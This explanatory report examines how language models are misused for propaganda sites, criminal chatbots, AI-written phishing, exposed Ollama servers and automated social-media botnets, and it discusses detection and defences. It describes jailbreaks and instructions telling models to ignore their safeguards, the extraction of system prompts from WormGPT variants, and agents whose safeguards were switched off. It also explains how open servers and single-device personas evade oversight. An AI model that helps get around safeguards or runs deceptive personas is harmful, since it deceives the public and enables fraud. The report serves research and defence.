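That is much further than most AI propaganda spreads, judging by AI companies' own investigations, which found little sharing. But the rating reflects stories like the yacht one, which people carefully fabricated. It doesn't show that anybody read the thousands of rewritten articles around them. The scale also measures how far a claim spreads, not how many people believe it.

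Recorded Future has a commercial interest in the network looking dangerous, and it advises customers to track CopyCop with its products in the same report that gives the ratings. But academic researchers have also been impressed. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, one of the DCWeekly researchers, called the engagement on some stories "astounding" and attributed it to the influencers.

In internal reports, the operators claim that just 17 to 19 "counterparties" spreading the stories generated millions of views, but contractors have a reason to report flattering numbers to their sponsors.

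### Writing for chatbots

The filler articles may also be meant for AI models, which Dougan said in January 2025 he wanted to influence. Recorded Future describes two ways a large supply of propaganda could do this. A chatbot that searches the web may find the articles and use them in an answer, and a developer may include them in training data, where their claims would affect a future model's weights. Neither requires a human reader. Repetition helps because a chatbot can treat a false story on ten sites as if it had ten separate sources.

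Another Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency, has had a similar idea. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia creates fake Wikipedia-style sites to influence AI and users* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on the US-sanctioned company's leaked plans to mislead AI systems and search engines with fake websites and copies of Wikipedia.

Recorded Future shows that Dougan intended to do this, but it does not measure whether CopyCop has changed any chatbot's answers. It recommends that AI companies keep known propaganda sites out of their search indexes, and says that fact-checks help because chatbots can find those too.

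### The operation in 2026

Storm-1516 remained active throughout 2026. It tried to stir up voters before state elections in two eastern German states. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes a campaign to undermine international confidence in the Baltic states' ability to defend themselves. Shortly before the American midterms, YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reported that the operation had spread false claims about three candidates.

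Gnidaproject found, however, that the operators have changed their methods. Since 2025 they have usually set up a throwaway site for each story and built large networks only for major campaigns, such as the one around Moldova's parliamentary election, for which they created at least 175 sites. They also use the names of real outlets. In October 2026 researchers linked the operation to a copy of the Ukrainian news site Euromaidan Press, which was used to blame Ukraine for a Russian strike on Kramatorsk (Shandra, 2026, *A Russian disinformation campaign cloned Euromaidan Press to blame Ukraine*).

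Russian campaigns' impersonation of news outlets grew 850% in a year, according to *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* by NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sites. Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026) reports that NewsGuard counted 906 fake reports under the names of 163 outlets between March 2023 and September 2026. The total covers three campaigns, one of which is Storm-1516.

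A story under the logo of Euronews, the brand CopyCop's operators impersonated most often, looks respectable without rewritten articles around it as filler. If the operators rely more on stolen names and single-use sites, they need fewer of those articles, and the Llama server matters less to them than it did in 2024.

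## Criminal chatbots and unsecured model servers

CopyCop's operators reportedly had a state-funded server. Criminals with less money or skill can more easily pay for a chatbot whose seller promises it will help with crime, or use a model that a stranger is running on a computer left open to the internet. The chatbots get more press, but most of those that researchers have identified ran on closed models.

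### WormGPT and the products that took its name

WormGPT went on sale on a hacking forum in June 2023. It became widely known the next month, when Kelley (2023) described it in *WormGPT*, a post for SlashNext, the security company that also produced the 1,265% phishing figure. Kelley asked it for an email pressuring an employee to pay a fake invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". The post ended with an offer to demonstrate SlashNext's email security product.

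WormGPT's maker, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told Krebs on Security (2023), a news site about computer crime, that the chatbot had "no difference from any other uncensored AI or even chatgpt with jailbreaks". A jailbreak is a request worded to get past a model's refusals. He said WormGPT used GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model with 6 billion weights that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. GPT-J dates from before developers routinely trained models to refuse, so he had no refusals to remove. He said WormGPT's large dataset set it apart. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the dataset allegedly included malware and phishing templates.

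By August 2023, WormGPT's developer was blocking requests about ransomware and financial crime and was trying to block fake-invoice emails. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) dates WormGPT's shutdown to 8 August, the day Krebs on Security published an interview with him.

He said that about 200 customers had paid. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an academic study of criminal chatbots, traced 84 payments worth $28,325 to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used. The last arrived on 12 September, so either the shutdown was later than Simonovich thinks or people kept paying for a product that no longer existed. The researchers paid for WormGPT and received nothing, and other buyers complained of the same thing. The revenue is therefore poor evidence of how many people used WormGPT to write scams.

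Other sellers then took over the WormGPT name. Simonovich, of the security company Cato Networks, gained access to two of the later WormGPTs and got both to reveal their standing instructions. The one advertised in October 2024 had instructions not to answer like the standard Mixtral, Mistral's open-weight model. The one advertised in February 2025 sent requests to Grok, xAI's commercial model, with instructions to ignore its safeguards.

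The instructions are decent evidence that the chatbot runs on Mixtral, because a seller would have little reason to mention the model otherwise. Simonovich also relies on technical details that the chatbot gave about itself, which are weaker evidence for the same reason as the knowledge cutoff in the CopyCop article. None of this shows that the seller self-hosted Mixtral, because inference providers also offer it.

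WormGPT 4 has been on sale since September 2025 for $50 a month. Unit 42 got it to write a ransom note and a working script that encrypts a victim's PDF files. Its makers will not say which model it uses or whether they trained one.

KawaiiGPT is a free program that Unit 42 first identified in July 2025. Its makers say they built the model themselves, but CyberScoop's *Underground AI models promise to be hackers ‘cyber pentesting waifu’* calls it a likely copy of an open-source or older commercial model. Unit 42 reproduces an update in which KawaiiGPT's creator mentions work involving Grok and Claude, so the program may only forward requests to commercial services.

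### Products that resell closed models

Lin and colleagues obtained nine criminal chatbot services in 2023 and identified the model behind seven of them. For four, they read the program's code, its web traffic or the page that hosted it. For the other three, they trained software to recognise which of six candidate models had produced an answer. The software was right roughly 87% of the time in tests, and its results matched clues from the services.

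Six of the seven used OpenAI's models. The researchers also found 198 free criminal chatbots on two public platforms, and only two of these chatbots used an open-weight model.

In February 2026, Google revealed that Xanthorox ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini. Its sellers had advertised it as a custom, self-hosted AI that protected customers' privacy. Its makers had connected Open WebUI, the chat software that appeared at a web address linked to Dougan, to other companies' models.

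| Product | Model | Open or closed | Basis for the identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | GPT-J 6B | Open | Its maker's statement |
| FreedomGPT (2023) | A stripped Llama 2 | Open | Clues on its site, matched by software |
| BadGPT, XXXGPT, EscapeGPT (2023) | GPT-3.5 | Closed | Web traffic, hosting page, software |
| Evil-GPT, WolfGPT, DarkGPT (2023) | OpenAI's older Davinci models | Closed | Program code, software |
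| WormGPT (October 2024) | Mixtral | Open | Leaked instructions |
| WormGPT (February 2025) | Grok | Closed | Leaked instructions |
| KawaiiGPT (July 2025) | Unknown | Unknown | Its makers claim to have built it |
| WormGPT 4 (September 2025) | Unknown | Unknown | Its makers will not say |
| Xanthorox (exposed 2026) | Gemini and others | Closed | Google's investigation |

Eight of the eleven products whose model was identified used closed models. This probably overstates closed models' share of the trade, because they are easier to detect. Xanthorox's requests, for example, went through Google. Most of the eleven also date from 2023, when open models were much weaker. CyberScoop reported in 2025 that sellers usually build these products from open-source models, with the Grok version as an exception.

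A product that depends on a closed model can suddenly stop working if the provider retires the model or cuts off access. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT all failed when OpenAI retired its Davinci models in January 2024, although OpenAI had not done so to stop them. Google disabled the accounts and projects that it linked to Xanthorox. FreedomGPT used its own copy of Llama, which no developer could have disabled, and the service was still available in March 2024. Three services that relied on jailbreaks were also still available then, which suggests that closed providers were making little effort to find them.

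Sellers can also get around account bans by using stolen API keys, the codes that identify a company's paying customers. Google describes a black market in these keys. When a criminal uses one, the provider bills the victim and records the activity under the victim's name.

### What the buyers got

Lin and colleagues asked each of the nine services for 15 phishing emails and counted how many were readable and got past a spam filter. Two-thirds of WolfGPT's emails met both criteria, partly because they were short and so contained fewer of the words the filter checks for. None of the other services exceeded 27%. Price did not predict quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and produced no emails that met both criteria, while Evil-GPT cost $10 and produced four.

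The emails also did badly with human readers. The researchers showed 83 American adults genuine emails, phishing emails from criminal chatbots, and phishing emails written by people before GPT-3.5 existed. Participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails and 69% of the human-written ones. Most of the chatbots' emails urgently demanded account details or money, which made readers suspicious, while most of the human-written ones invited a reply or pointed to an attachment. The test hid senders' addresses and links, which often give a scam away in practice. Participants were wary in general and mistook more than a third of the genuine emails for phishing.

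These were 2023 models, and current ones write much better. The newer products still seem unremarkable compared with the models they imitate. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told CyberScoop that most AI-generated malware in his company's tests was easy to detect. He was more worried that a beginner could now ask for help without knowing the technical terms.

Much of what the sellers offered was therefore marketing. They sold an existing model, either jailbroken or already willing to answer harmful requests, under a menacing name. This has some value to buyers who can't write a jailbreak or install a model, but it adds little to what the underlying model can do. Rapid7, another security company, treats WormGPT as a case study in criminal branding.

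Security companies helped publicize the brand. SlashNext, Cato and Palo Alto Networks all sell protection against the attacks they describe. Palo Alto's Unit 42 calls these chatbots "a new baseline for digital risk" based on two products, each with around 500 self-reported users or channel subscribers. The companies' findings about which model a product uses are still useful, since the actual model was often less alarming than the seller claimed, but their statements about the scale of the threat deserve more doubt.

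### Whether AI-written phishing works

The best evidence of what a capable model can do for a phisher comes from experiments in which researchers send harmless phishing emails and count the clicks. A badly made criminal chatbot doesn't show how much a better model could help. Click rates also measure how people respond to the writing, which the site totals behind McKinsey's phishing chart do not.

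*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), an early experiment led by Fredrik Heiding of Harvard, tested phishing emails on 112 recruited participants. Generic emails got clicks from 19–28% of recipients, and GPT-4's emails from 30–44%. Emails that experts designed by hand, using a set of rules for exploiting mental shortcuts, got clicks from 69–79%.

The gap had closed in the next experiment. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, tested 101 people with spear phishing, phishing tailored to its target. AI agents using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both closed models, searched the web for information on each person and wrote an email based on it. The fully automated emails got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same as emails by human experts. AI emails written with human help got 56%,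 and the control emails got 12%.

With about 25 people in each group, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from roughly 35% to 72%. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that the tailored emails worked better than the control emails, but it is too small to show that AI does as well as an expert.

### The experiment on 7,741 university staff

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger test, covering all 7,741 staff addresses they collected at a German university. They presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. It is also the most relevant test to open weights, because the researchers ran open-weight models on their own hardware. They did so because they assumed an attacker who wants to leave no records with an AI company.

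The software searched the web for each email address and found public information for 4,010 people. Models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Phi families, none with more than 14 billion weights, summarised the results, chose a plausible fictitious sender and wrote the email. The models were ordinary releases whose refusal training had not been removed. Many of the emails were conference invitations or offers of collaboration, which contain little that models are trained to refuse.

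| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by open models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The human was a senior phishing researcher who spent five minutes reading about each target and two minutes writing. The group was small, but even the low end of the plausible range for its rate, about 17%, is well above the open models' result. The open models' rate would be 10.4% instead of 10.0% if it were calculated from delivered emails, as in the other three rows.

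Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation nearly triples the click rate, but they are comparing different kinds of people. Everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, while most of those who got a generic one had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Public information | Personalised by open models | Generic, by GPT-4o | Generic, by a human |
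|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Moderate | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Averaged over the three groups, personalised emails got about one and a half times as many clicks as GPT-4o's generic email and about twice as many as the human's. These ratios are rough because each generic figure is based on only about 100 people. Personalisation clearly helps, but probably by less than the headline figure.

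People with a lot of public information about them were the least likely to click, and for them the personalised email did barely better than a generic one. The researchers found that when the models had more facts, they paraphrased more and strayed from the details that would have made an email convincing.

Personalising 4,010 emails took about 50 hours on one graphics card and cost about $120, or three cents each, including the web searches. The human needed nearly 12 hours for 100 emails. An attacker who wants one password from a large organisation may prefer thousands of fairly good emails to a hundred excellent ones.

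Several features of the experiment could have lowered the click rates. The university regularly trains its staff to spot phishing and had warned them to expect an exercise. In a small side trial, ChatGPT also produced better profiles of the targets than the local models did. Exempting the emails from the university's spam filter could have raised the rates, but perhaps not by much, since the university's defences flagged only one of 3,949 emails in a separate test. The filter could have caught the campaign by its reused sender names, but the text contained little it could detect, and criminals who run a model themselves can leave out any hidden mark meant to identify AI writing.

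Clicking a link is also only the first step of a scam. None of the three experiments measured how many people would have entered a password. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, can also make a stolen password useless. The researchers' institute, BIFOLD, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts and to limit what an intruder can reach from them.

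Closed models matched the experts in one experiment and small open models fell well short in another, but the participants, settings and human writers all differed. Nobody has run both kinds of model through the same large test. The small open models also struggled to produce well-structured emails until the researchers fine-tuned them on examples written by GPT-4o, a closed model.

### Model servers left open to the internet

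An attacker needs hardware to run a model like those. A survey by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys suggests that thousands of people are accidentally making theirs available for others to use.

SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, describes 293 days of scanning the internet for computers running Ollama, the program that Dougan's script restarted. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on. The computer's owner can change a setting to let other computers reach Ollama, and some do this without adding a password or firewall. The scans looked for hosts (internet-connected machines) on which Ollama answered requests from the internet.

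Over almost ten months, the scanners recorded 7.23 million such answers from 175,108 hosts in 130 countries, though far fewer hosts were available at any one time. They saw 36% of the hosts only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for 76% of all observations. These are the relevant hosts for a criminal who needs a dependable server. NewMaxx (2026) gives a later estimate, by the security company Cyera, of roughly 300,000 exposed Ollama servers in May 2026.

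About 30% of the hosts were in China and 20% in the United States. The Hacker News (2026) lists Germany, France, South Korea, India, Russia, Singapore, Brazil and the United Kingdom as having the next most hosts. Some hosts were in big commercial data centres and others on home or office connections. SentinelOne could not classify the network for 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method.

Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 were the most common model families. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion weights, found on 26% of hosts. The model that wrote the personalised emails in the German experiment was about that size.

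### Using someone else's hardware

Anyone who finds an unsecured host can send requests to its model as the owner would. The model runs on the owner's computer, and the owner pays for the electricity. As with self-hosting, no AI company sees the requests. If the host is on a home connection, any traffic it sends to websites appears to come from a household, which many sites trust more than a data centre. Nearly half of the hosts advertised that their models could use tools, such as running code or contacting other systems, so some intruders could do more than generate text.

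Unsecured servers probably attract criminals more for their anonymity than for the free computing that SentinelOne stresses. Computing was already cheap, and a phisher who borrowed a server to write the German experiment's 4,010 emails would have saved about $100. A criminal who rents a graphics card has to pay someone, which leaves a record, and one who buys a chatbot like Xanthorox may be sending every request to Google. Using an unsecured host leaves no record of payment and no record of requests with a company like Google. The user also doesn't have to install a model.

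### What the survey shows about abuse

The survey's scans could detect that a host was available, which models it had and sometimes how its owner had configured it. They could not detect what people asked the models to write, so the survey measured only the opportunity for misuse.

System prompts, a model's standing instructions, offer the closest thing to evidence of misuse. According to the Reuters report in Carrier Management, the researchers could read these for roughly a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those, or just under 2% of all the models they observed, could enable harmful activity. The possible harms included scams, hate speech, theft of personal data and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. SentinelOne also counted at least 201 hosts, about one in 900, with a standard set of instructions to ignore safeguards. This count is a minimum because most instructions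 were hidden.

The share of servers that criminals use could be higher or lower than 7.5%. An owner who tells a model to ignore its safeguards might be a fraudster, a security researcher or someone writing violent fiction. And criminals can send phishing requests to a server whose owner gave the model harmless instructions.

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that people were using this spare capacity for all kinds of purposes, "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal". He may well be right, but the published survey does not document any phishing campaign run on a stranger's server. Investigators would need records from the hosts to find one, and an owner who left a server open by accident is unlikely to be keeping them. SentinelOne and Censys both sell security products, which gives them a reason to emphasise the danger, although others can check their count of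 hosts with their own scans.

Reuters asked the companies behind the software and the models to respond. Meta would not discuss a developer's responsibility for later abuse, but pointed to its optional protection tools and its guide to responsible use. Microsoft, which makes Phi, said that open models play an important role but that criminals can misuse them if developers release them without suitable safeguards. It said that it assesses the risks of people running a model on internet-exposed servers before releasing it, and watches for new patterns of misuse. Google, Anthropic and Ollama did not answer questions. Ollama is in the best position to make its program require a password before strangers can use it.

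## Spreading the content through automated accounts

Phishing emails are sent directly to their targets, but people spreading propaganda have to find an audience. On social media, they need accounts that the platform won't delete and that strangers will believe. CopyCop's operators relied on influencers who already had followers, an option most people running fake accounts don't have.

Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, distinguish writing false claims from manipulating what surrounds them, such as comments, user profiles and signs of popularity. A language model can also help with the second by inventing a persona and keeping up its conversations, but it can't make a platform trust a new account.

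### GPT-4chan

In 2022 the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, the open-weight model that WormGPT's maker later said he used. Kilcher trained it on old posts from /pol/, a message board on the website 4chan where many users express racist and antisemitic views. He called the result GPT-4chan and connected it to bots that posted on the same board as if they were people. According to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, the bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, including 15,000 within 24 hours. Kilcher said those 15,000 made up more than a tenth of all posts on the board that day.

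4chan is about the easiest place to try this. People post anonymously, so the bots needed no profiles or followers, and hateful posts didn't look out of place. Users still became suspicious, mainly because the same poster kept appearing, and Kilcher said they wondered why somebody from the Seychelles was in every thread. Vee (2022) reports in *Automated Trolling* that users, who constantly suspect government infiltrators, took a few days to work out that these were bots instead. Kilcher then adjusted the bots and sent them back.

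He published the model on Hugging Face but did not release the bots' code. He argued that the release made automated hate speech no easier to spread, because most websites require a login, which would have defeated his method, and even 4chan had blocked him. The Gradient replied that he had saved other people several steps by giving them a finished model and the code to run it. The release spared others the work of fine-tuning, but anyone who wanted to use the model on another site still had to get accounts there.

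Hugging Face restricted access to the model, using a feature it had rushed out in response, and soon disabled downloads. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said in AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* that the company would probably have tried to discourage the experiment if Kilcher had asked. But Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face said Kilcher had contacted the company before the release, when the feature for restricting access wasn't ready.

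Hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement condemning the deployment. Kilcher called it a prank and challenged his critics to name one concrete harm that existing models could not also have caused. The Gradient considered this a poor defence because, only days after the release, there had been little time to document harm.

### The fox8 botnet

The fox8 botnet was a group of at least 1,140 automated Twitter accounts under common control. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found it because its operator had carelessly posted some of ChatGPT's refusals as tweets. Those refusals often contained the phrase "as an AI language model", so the researchers searched for tweets with those words and found 12,226, from 9,112 accounts.

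Most of these accounts probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers, but some of the others kept linking to the same three websites. One was fox8.news, which had no connection with the real broadcaster of that name. The researchers identified all the accounts that linked to any of the three sites. These accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and many used stolen selfies. The websites republished articles from real outlets and urged visitors to install suspicious software.

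Yang and Menczer think the botnet used ChatGPT, a closed model, because some of the accidentally posted refusals mentioned OpenAI. Of the 1,205 tweets that exposed the accounts, 81% were refusals to write something harmful. The model's refusal training therefore helped expose the botnet, though it didn't stop the operator. A model with its safeguards removed would have refused less and left fewer such clues. Yang and Menczer expected operators to switch to open models without safeguards or to filter out the telltale phrases.

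The accounts had an average of 74 followers, about 14 of which were other fox8 accounts. Most were more than seven years old, but the three websites dated only from February 2023. The operator had therefore probably acquired existing accounts, which look more genuine than new ones.

### What GoLaxy claimed and what it did

GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, sells software for monitoring public opinion. In 2025 an institute at Vanderbilt University began releasing nearly 400 pages of the company's internal documents, which a disgruntled employee appears to have leaked. In *The GoLaxy Documents*, Goldstein and Benson describe GoLaxy as a company that harvests data, profiles individuals and "deploys AI-driven propaganda at scale". Vanderbilt University (2025) said, slightly more cautiously, that GoLaxy had "apparently deployed" such campaigns in Hong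 Kong and Taiwan.

The documents are better evidence of data collection than of automated propaganda. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) compares many of GoLaxy's claims with what officials and outside experts knew.

| Subject | GoLaxy's claim in the documents | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its "Smart Propaganda System" | It can write high-quality content and counterattack in real time | Nothing establishes that GoLaxy used it to generate and distribute posts automatically |
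| Hong Kong's 2020 security law | GoLaxy identified 180,000 Twitter accounts and spread messages playing down opposition | The effect is unknown |
| China's Covid lockdown | It amplified Elon Musk's praise of Chinese policy, using fake Facebook accounts | Public opposition still forced a change of policy |
| Taiwan's 2024 election | It recommended messages that would exploit divisions | The party it opposed stayed in power but lost ground; experts disagree about the effect |
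| United States | It holds profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress | Former officials say the US saw no GoLaxy campaign there |
| Chinese intelligence | It has worked for the Ministry of State Security | Former US officials say American spy agencies confirmed this |

GoLaxy denied creating a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections. It called the newspaper's information about it "misinformation" and said it was not affiliated with any government body. But after the newspaper contacted it, the company began removing references to its national security work from its website.

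The evidence that GoLaxy used DeepSeek for propaganda is thin. Most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before DeepSeek released the models that made it famous. The New York Times relied on a statement on GoLaxy's website that the company's public-facing platform had begun using DeepSeek. Thomson, in The Register, quotes Goldstein as saying that some of the documents also mention DeepSeek. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, a report for the German Marshall Fund, notes that GoLaxy is among the Chinese companies that credit DeepSeek with improving their monitoring of public opinion. But GoLaxy could have used DeepSeek to monitor what people post without using it to run fake accounts.

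Ohlberg also reports that GoLaxy was short of money and struggled to create fake personas on sites such as Facebook. Because Western platforms can detect accounts that act in bulk, the company made each persona post from a single device with a stable internet address and keep to one time zone. This made the accounts harder to link but more expensive to run in large numbers. Other researchers found that the accounts named in the files were at an early stage and not yet running sophisticated campaigns. Ohlberg believes that in April 2026 fully autonomous systems were still mostly in testing and people still operated most of the industry's fake accounts.

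Generative AI solves these companies' shortage of staff who can write well in foreign languages, but it doesn't prevent Facebook from shutting down their accounts.

### Agents that run the accounts themselves

By 2026 some operators had automated much more of the work. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes how Iran, China and two Israeli companies ran campaigns using AI agents, programs in which a language model operates software and completes tasks on its own. The agents opened fake accounts, filled them with posts and coordinated the messages across accounts. According to US officials, the agents ran on Chinese open-weight models, and in most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally have prevented this use.

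People who knew about the campaigns called them crude. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary residents of American cities and tagged journalists and politicians in comments. They had nearly 80,000 followers. The fox8 accounts had a similar number, about 84,000, counting a follower once for each account they followed. Follower counts don't show how many followers are real or how many of them read the posts.

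One of the Israeli companies was IntelEye, whose founders had worked for the spyware firm NSO Group. A US security official said its AI agents created thousands of accounts and posted both for and against the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, before a national election. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, described the operation differently in The Jerusalem Post's *State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*. He said the company had bought 10,000 existing accounts and handed them to agents running on DeepSeek, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents left comments to increase engagement, without much success. Sellek said the work was defensive research and that IntelEye does not run influence campaigns.

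Sellek has a reason to play down the results, and most of the other claims come from anonymous officials. But a 90% loss of accounts is plausible, and replacing the lost accounts would have cost money no matter how cheap it was to generate the comments with DeepSeek.

### The argument about AI swarms

The best-known warning about such campaigns comes from Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which the journal Science published in January 2026. Its 22 authors include Menczer, who studied fox8. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

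- keep persistent identities and memories
- coordinate toward shared goals while varying what they write
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond
- need little human oversight
- can work across several platforms.

Older botnets repeated the same message on a schedule. A swarm of accounts run by language models could join a local parents' group, learn how its members talk and spend months there before mentioning an election. It could also try many versions of a message and keep using the ones that got the best response.

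The central danger is false consensus. People form opinions partly by looking at what others seem to think. This is often sensible, because many people's judgements together can be more accurate than an expert's, but only if those judgements are independent. A thousand comments from one operator contain no more evidence than one comment, yet they look like a thousand people agreeing. Readers who are deceived may then repeat the claim, adding genuine agreement to the fake. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that swarms of automated accounts could drive journalists and politicians out of public life by harassing them with abusive messages tailored to each target.

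The main reason for doubt is that automated accounts may reach few people, and the article includes some of the evidence. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election, just 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as an example of the limits of human labour, which AI could overcome. But the limit could equally have been people's attention, in which case additional AI agents would mostly produce posts that only other agents read.

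In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion. James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese information operations and takes GoLaxy seriously, told The New York Times that such operations "are harder than they sound" and that there are few good examples of success.

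Agents without followers can comment on posts that already have an audience, as the Iranian and IntelEye agents did. A false consensus doesn't require any single account to be popular, so a lack of followers weakens the swarm argument less than it weakens the case for automated news sites. The comments still have to stay visible, and IntelEye's apparently achieved little.

Releasing a swarm of automated accounts on a real platform to measure its effect would be unethical, so researchers use simulations. In *IO Factory*, Schroeder (2026) built an artificial social platform and ran influence campaigns on it with up to 100,000 agents. The software recorded who was behind each campaign, which agents saw which messages, and how numbers representing their beliefs changed afterwards. The campaigns ran from start to finish at that scale, and the agents' simulated beliefs changed.

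This doesn't show that people's beliefs would change, because the simulated population responds according to settings the researcher chose. The simulation is more useful for testing defences because the researcher knows which accounts are fake and can count how many a detector misses. That is hard to do on a real platform, where nobody has a complete list of the fake accounts.

### The proposed defences

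In their Science article, Schroeder and colleagues propose defences meant to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover, though they don't expect any of these to stop swarms completely. Their first proposal is for platforms to scan continuously for coordinated behaviour, with outside audits. They doubt that platforms will do this well voluntarily, since fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They also worry that governments could abuse a badly designed mandate, and suggest enforcing the rules through advertising markets and app stores.

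Users could also switch on "AI shields", which would label or hide posts that probably came from a swarm. A swarm could attack the shields by falsely reporting its opponents. Stronger proof that a person is behind each account would make fake accounts harder to create, but millions of people have no identity documents, and dissidents need anonymity. The researchers therefore suggest ways for people to prove they are real and still post anonymously.

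Other proposals include acting against companies that sell fake engagement and setting up an international network of researchers to share evidence. Another is to send out defensive agents with clearly labelled counter-messages. The researchers who propose this consider it the most dangerous option, because a government could use the same tools to suppress dissent.

### Finding coordination from behaviour

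Platforms can look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. The method has four basic steps:

1. Record what each account does, including when it posts, what it links to and whom it follows or reposts.
2. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
3. Compare the result with the similarity that unrelated accounts would show by chance.
4. Connect the pairs that are far above that level and look for clusters.

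Posting times can help identify accounts run by the same operator. If two people each post ten times a day at random, they will post in the same minute about 0.07 times a day on average (10 × 10 ÷ 1,440 minutes), or roughly once a fortnight. Two accounts that do so five times every day probably have the same operator. But real people sleep at night and react to the same events, such as a football goal, so their posts coincide more often than random ones, and suspect accounts have to be compared with genuine communities.

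Yang and Menczer made such a comparison for fox8, using the other accounts that had tweeted "as an AI language model" because many of them shared an interest in AI and might naturally talk to each other. The chance that one fox8 account had replied to another was 0.2%, about twelve times the rate in the comparison group. Follower counts within the botnet were also suspiciously uniform, whereas among real users a few accounts have many followers and most have few. The three websites shared an internet address and had registration dates within two days of each other.

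Examining the accounts one at a time was much less effective. Botometer, a tool that scores individual Twitter accounts on more than 1,000 features, classed almost all of the fox8 accounts as human. GPTZero, which looks for AI-written text, also missed them. OpenAI's text detector did better on a test set that was half bots and half people, but it flagged 815 of 1,986 random accounts. The researchers checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. The detector was unreliable on short texts and gave high scores to "thank you" and "amen".

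Behavioural detection works regardless of which model wrote the text, because the signals come from the accounts. An operator who runs DeepSeek on a private server leaves no record with an AI company, but the agents still have to log in to Facebook from a device and an internet address. They also have to promote the same cause, since that is why the operator controls them together.

Text can still help as one signal among several. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, inserted GPT-written messages into real social media data and then tried to recover the artificial campaigns. A detector scored each message, and the software then looked for likely AI messages that clustered by time, user and topic. This revealed clear campaign patterns that individual scores would not have shown. The same method found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated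 activity in data from the 2024 American election. That result is less certain than the result for the planted campaigns because nobody knows which election posts a model wrote.

Operators can adapt to detection because agents can vary their timing and wording far more easily than scripted bots. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites one controlled study in which detection accuracy exceeded 98% and another in which up to 29.6% of bots enhanced with language models escaped detection. Attackers can easily change their methods, while a platform that bans coordinated accounts too aggressively will ban real people, such as protesters who all agree to share the same link on the same evening.

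Some ways of disguising fake users remain expensive, however, even with better language models. If a thousand fake users share ten phones, the platform can link them through the phones. GoLaxy's approach requires each one to have its own phone and a stable connection, so an operator running a thousand must pay for a thousand of both or fake them convincingly.

Platforms hold the device and address records, while outside researchers usually have to work from public posts, which have become harder to get. Twitter ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023, and Yang and Menczer warned that this might make it impossible to repeat their study or find other botnets in the same way.

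## Experiments on what open models will write and whether it persuades

Investigators who find a fake news site or a botnet rarely learn for certain which model wrote the text, let alone whether readers believed it. In experiments, researchers choose the model and the request, so they know where the text came from. Some experiments test whether a model will write harmful text. Others have people read the text or chat with the model, and measure whether their opinions change.

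### An early test of three small models

*Open to misuse?* describes an early test that Giannaccini and Kleineidam ran around the end of 2023 for Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit in Berlin. They tried Dolly, Falcon and Zephyr, three open-weight models with 7 billion weights each. The work required basic coding skills and a subscription to Google Colab, which runs code on Google's computers.

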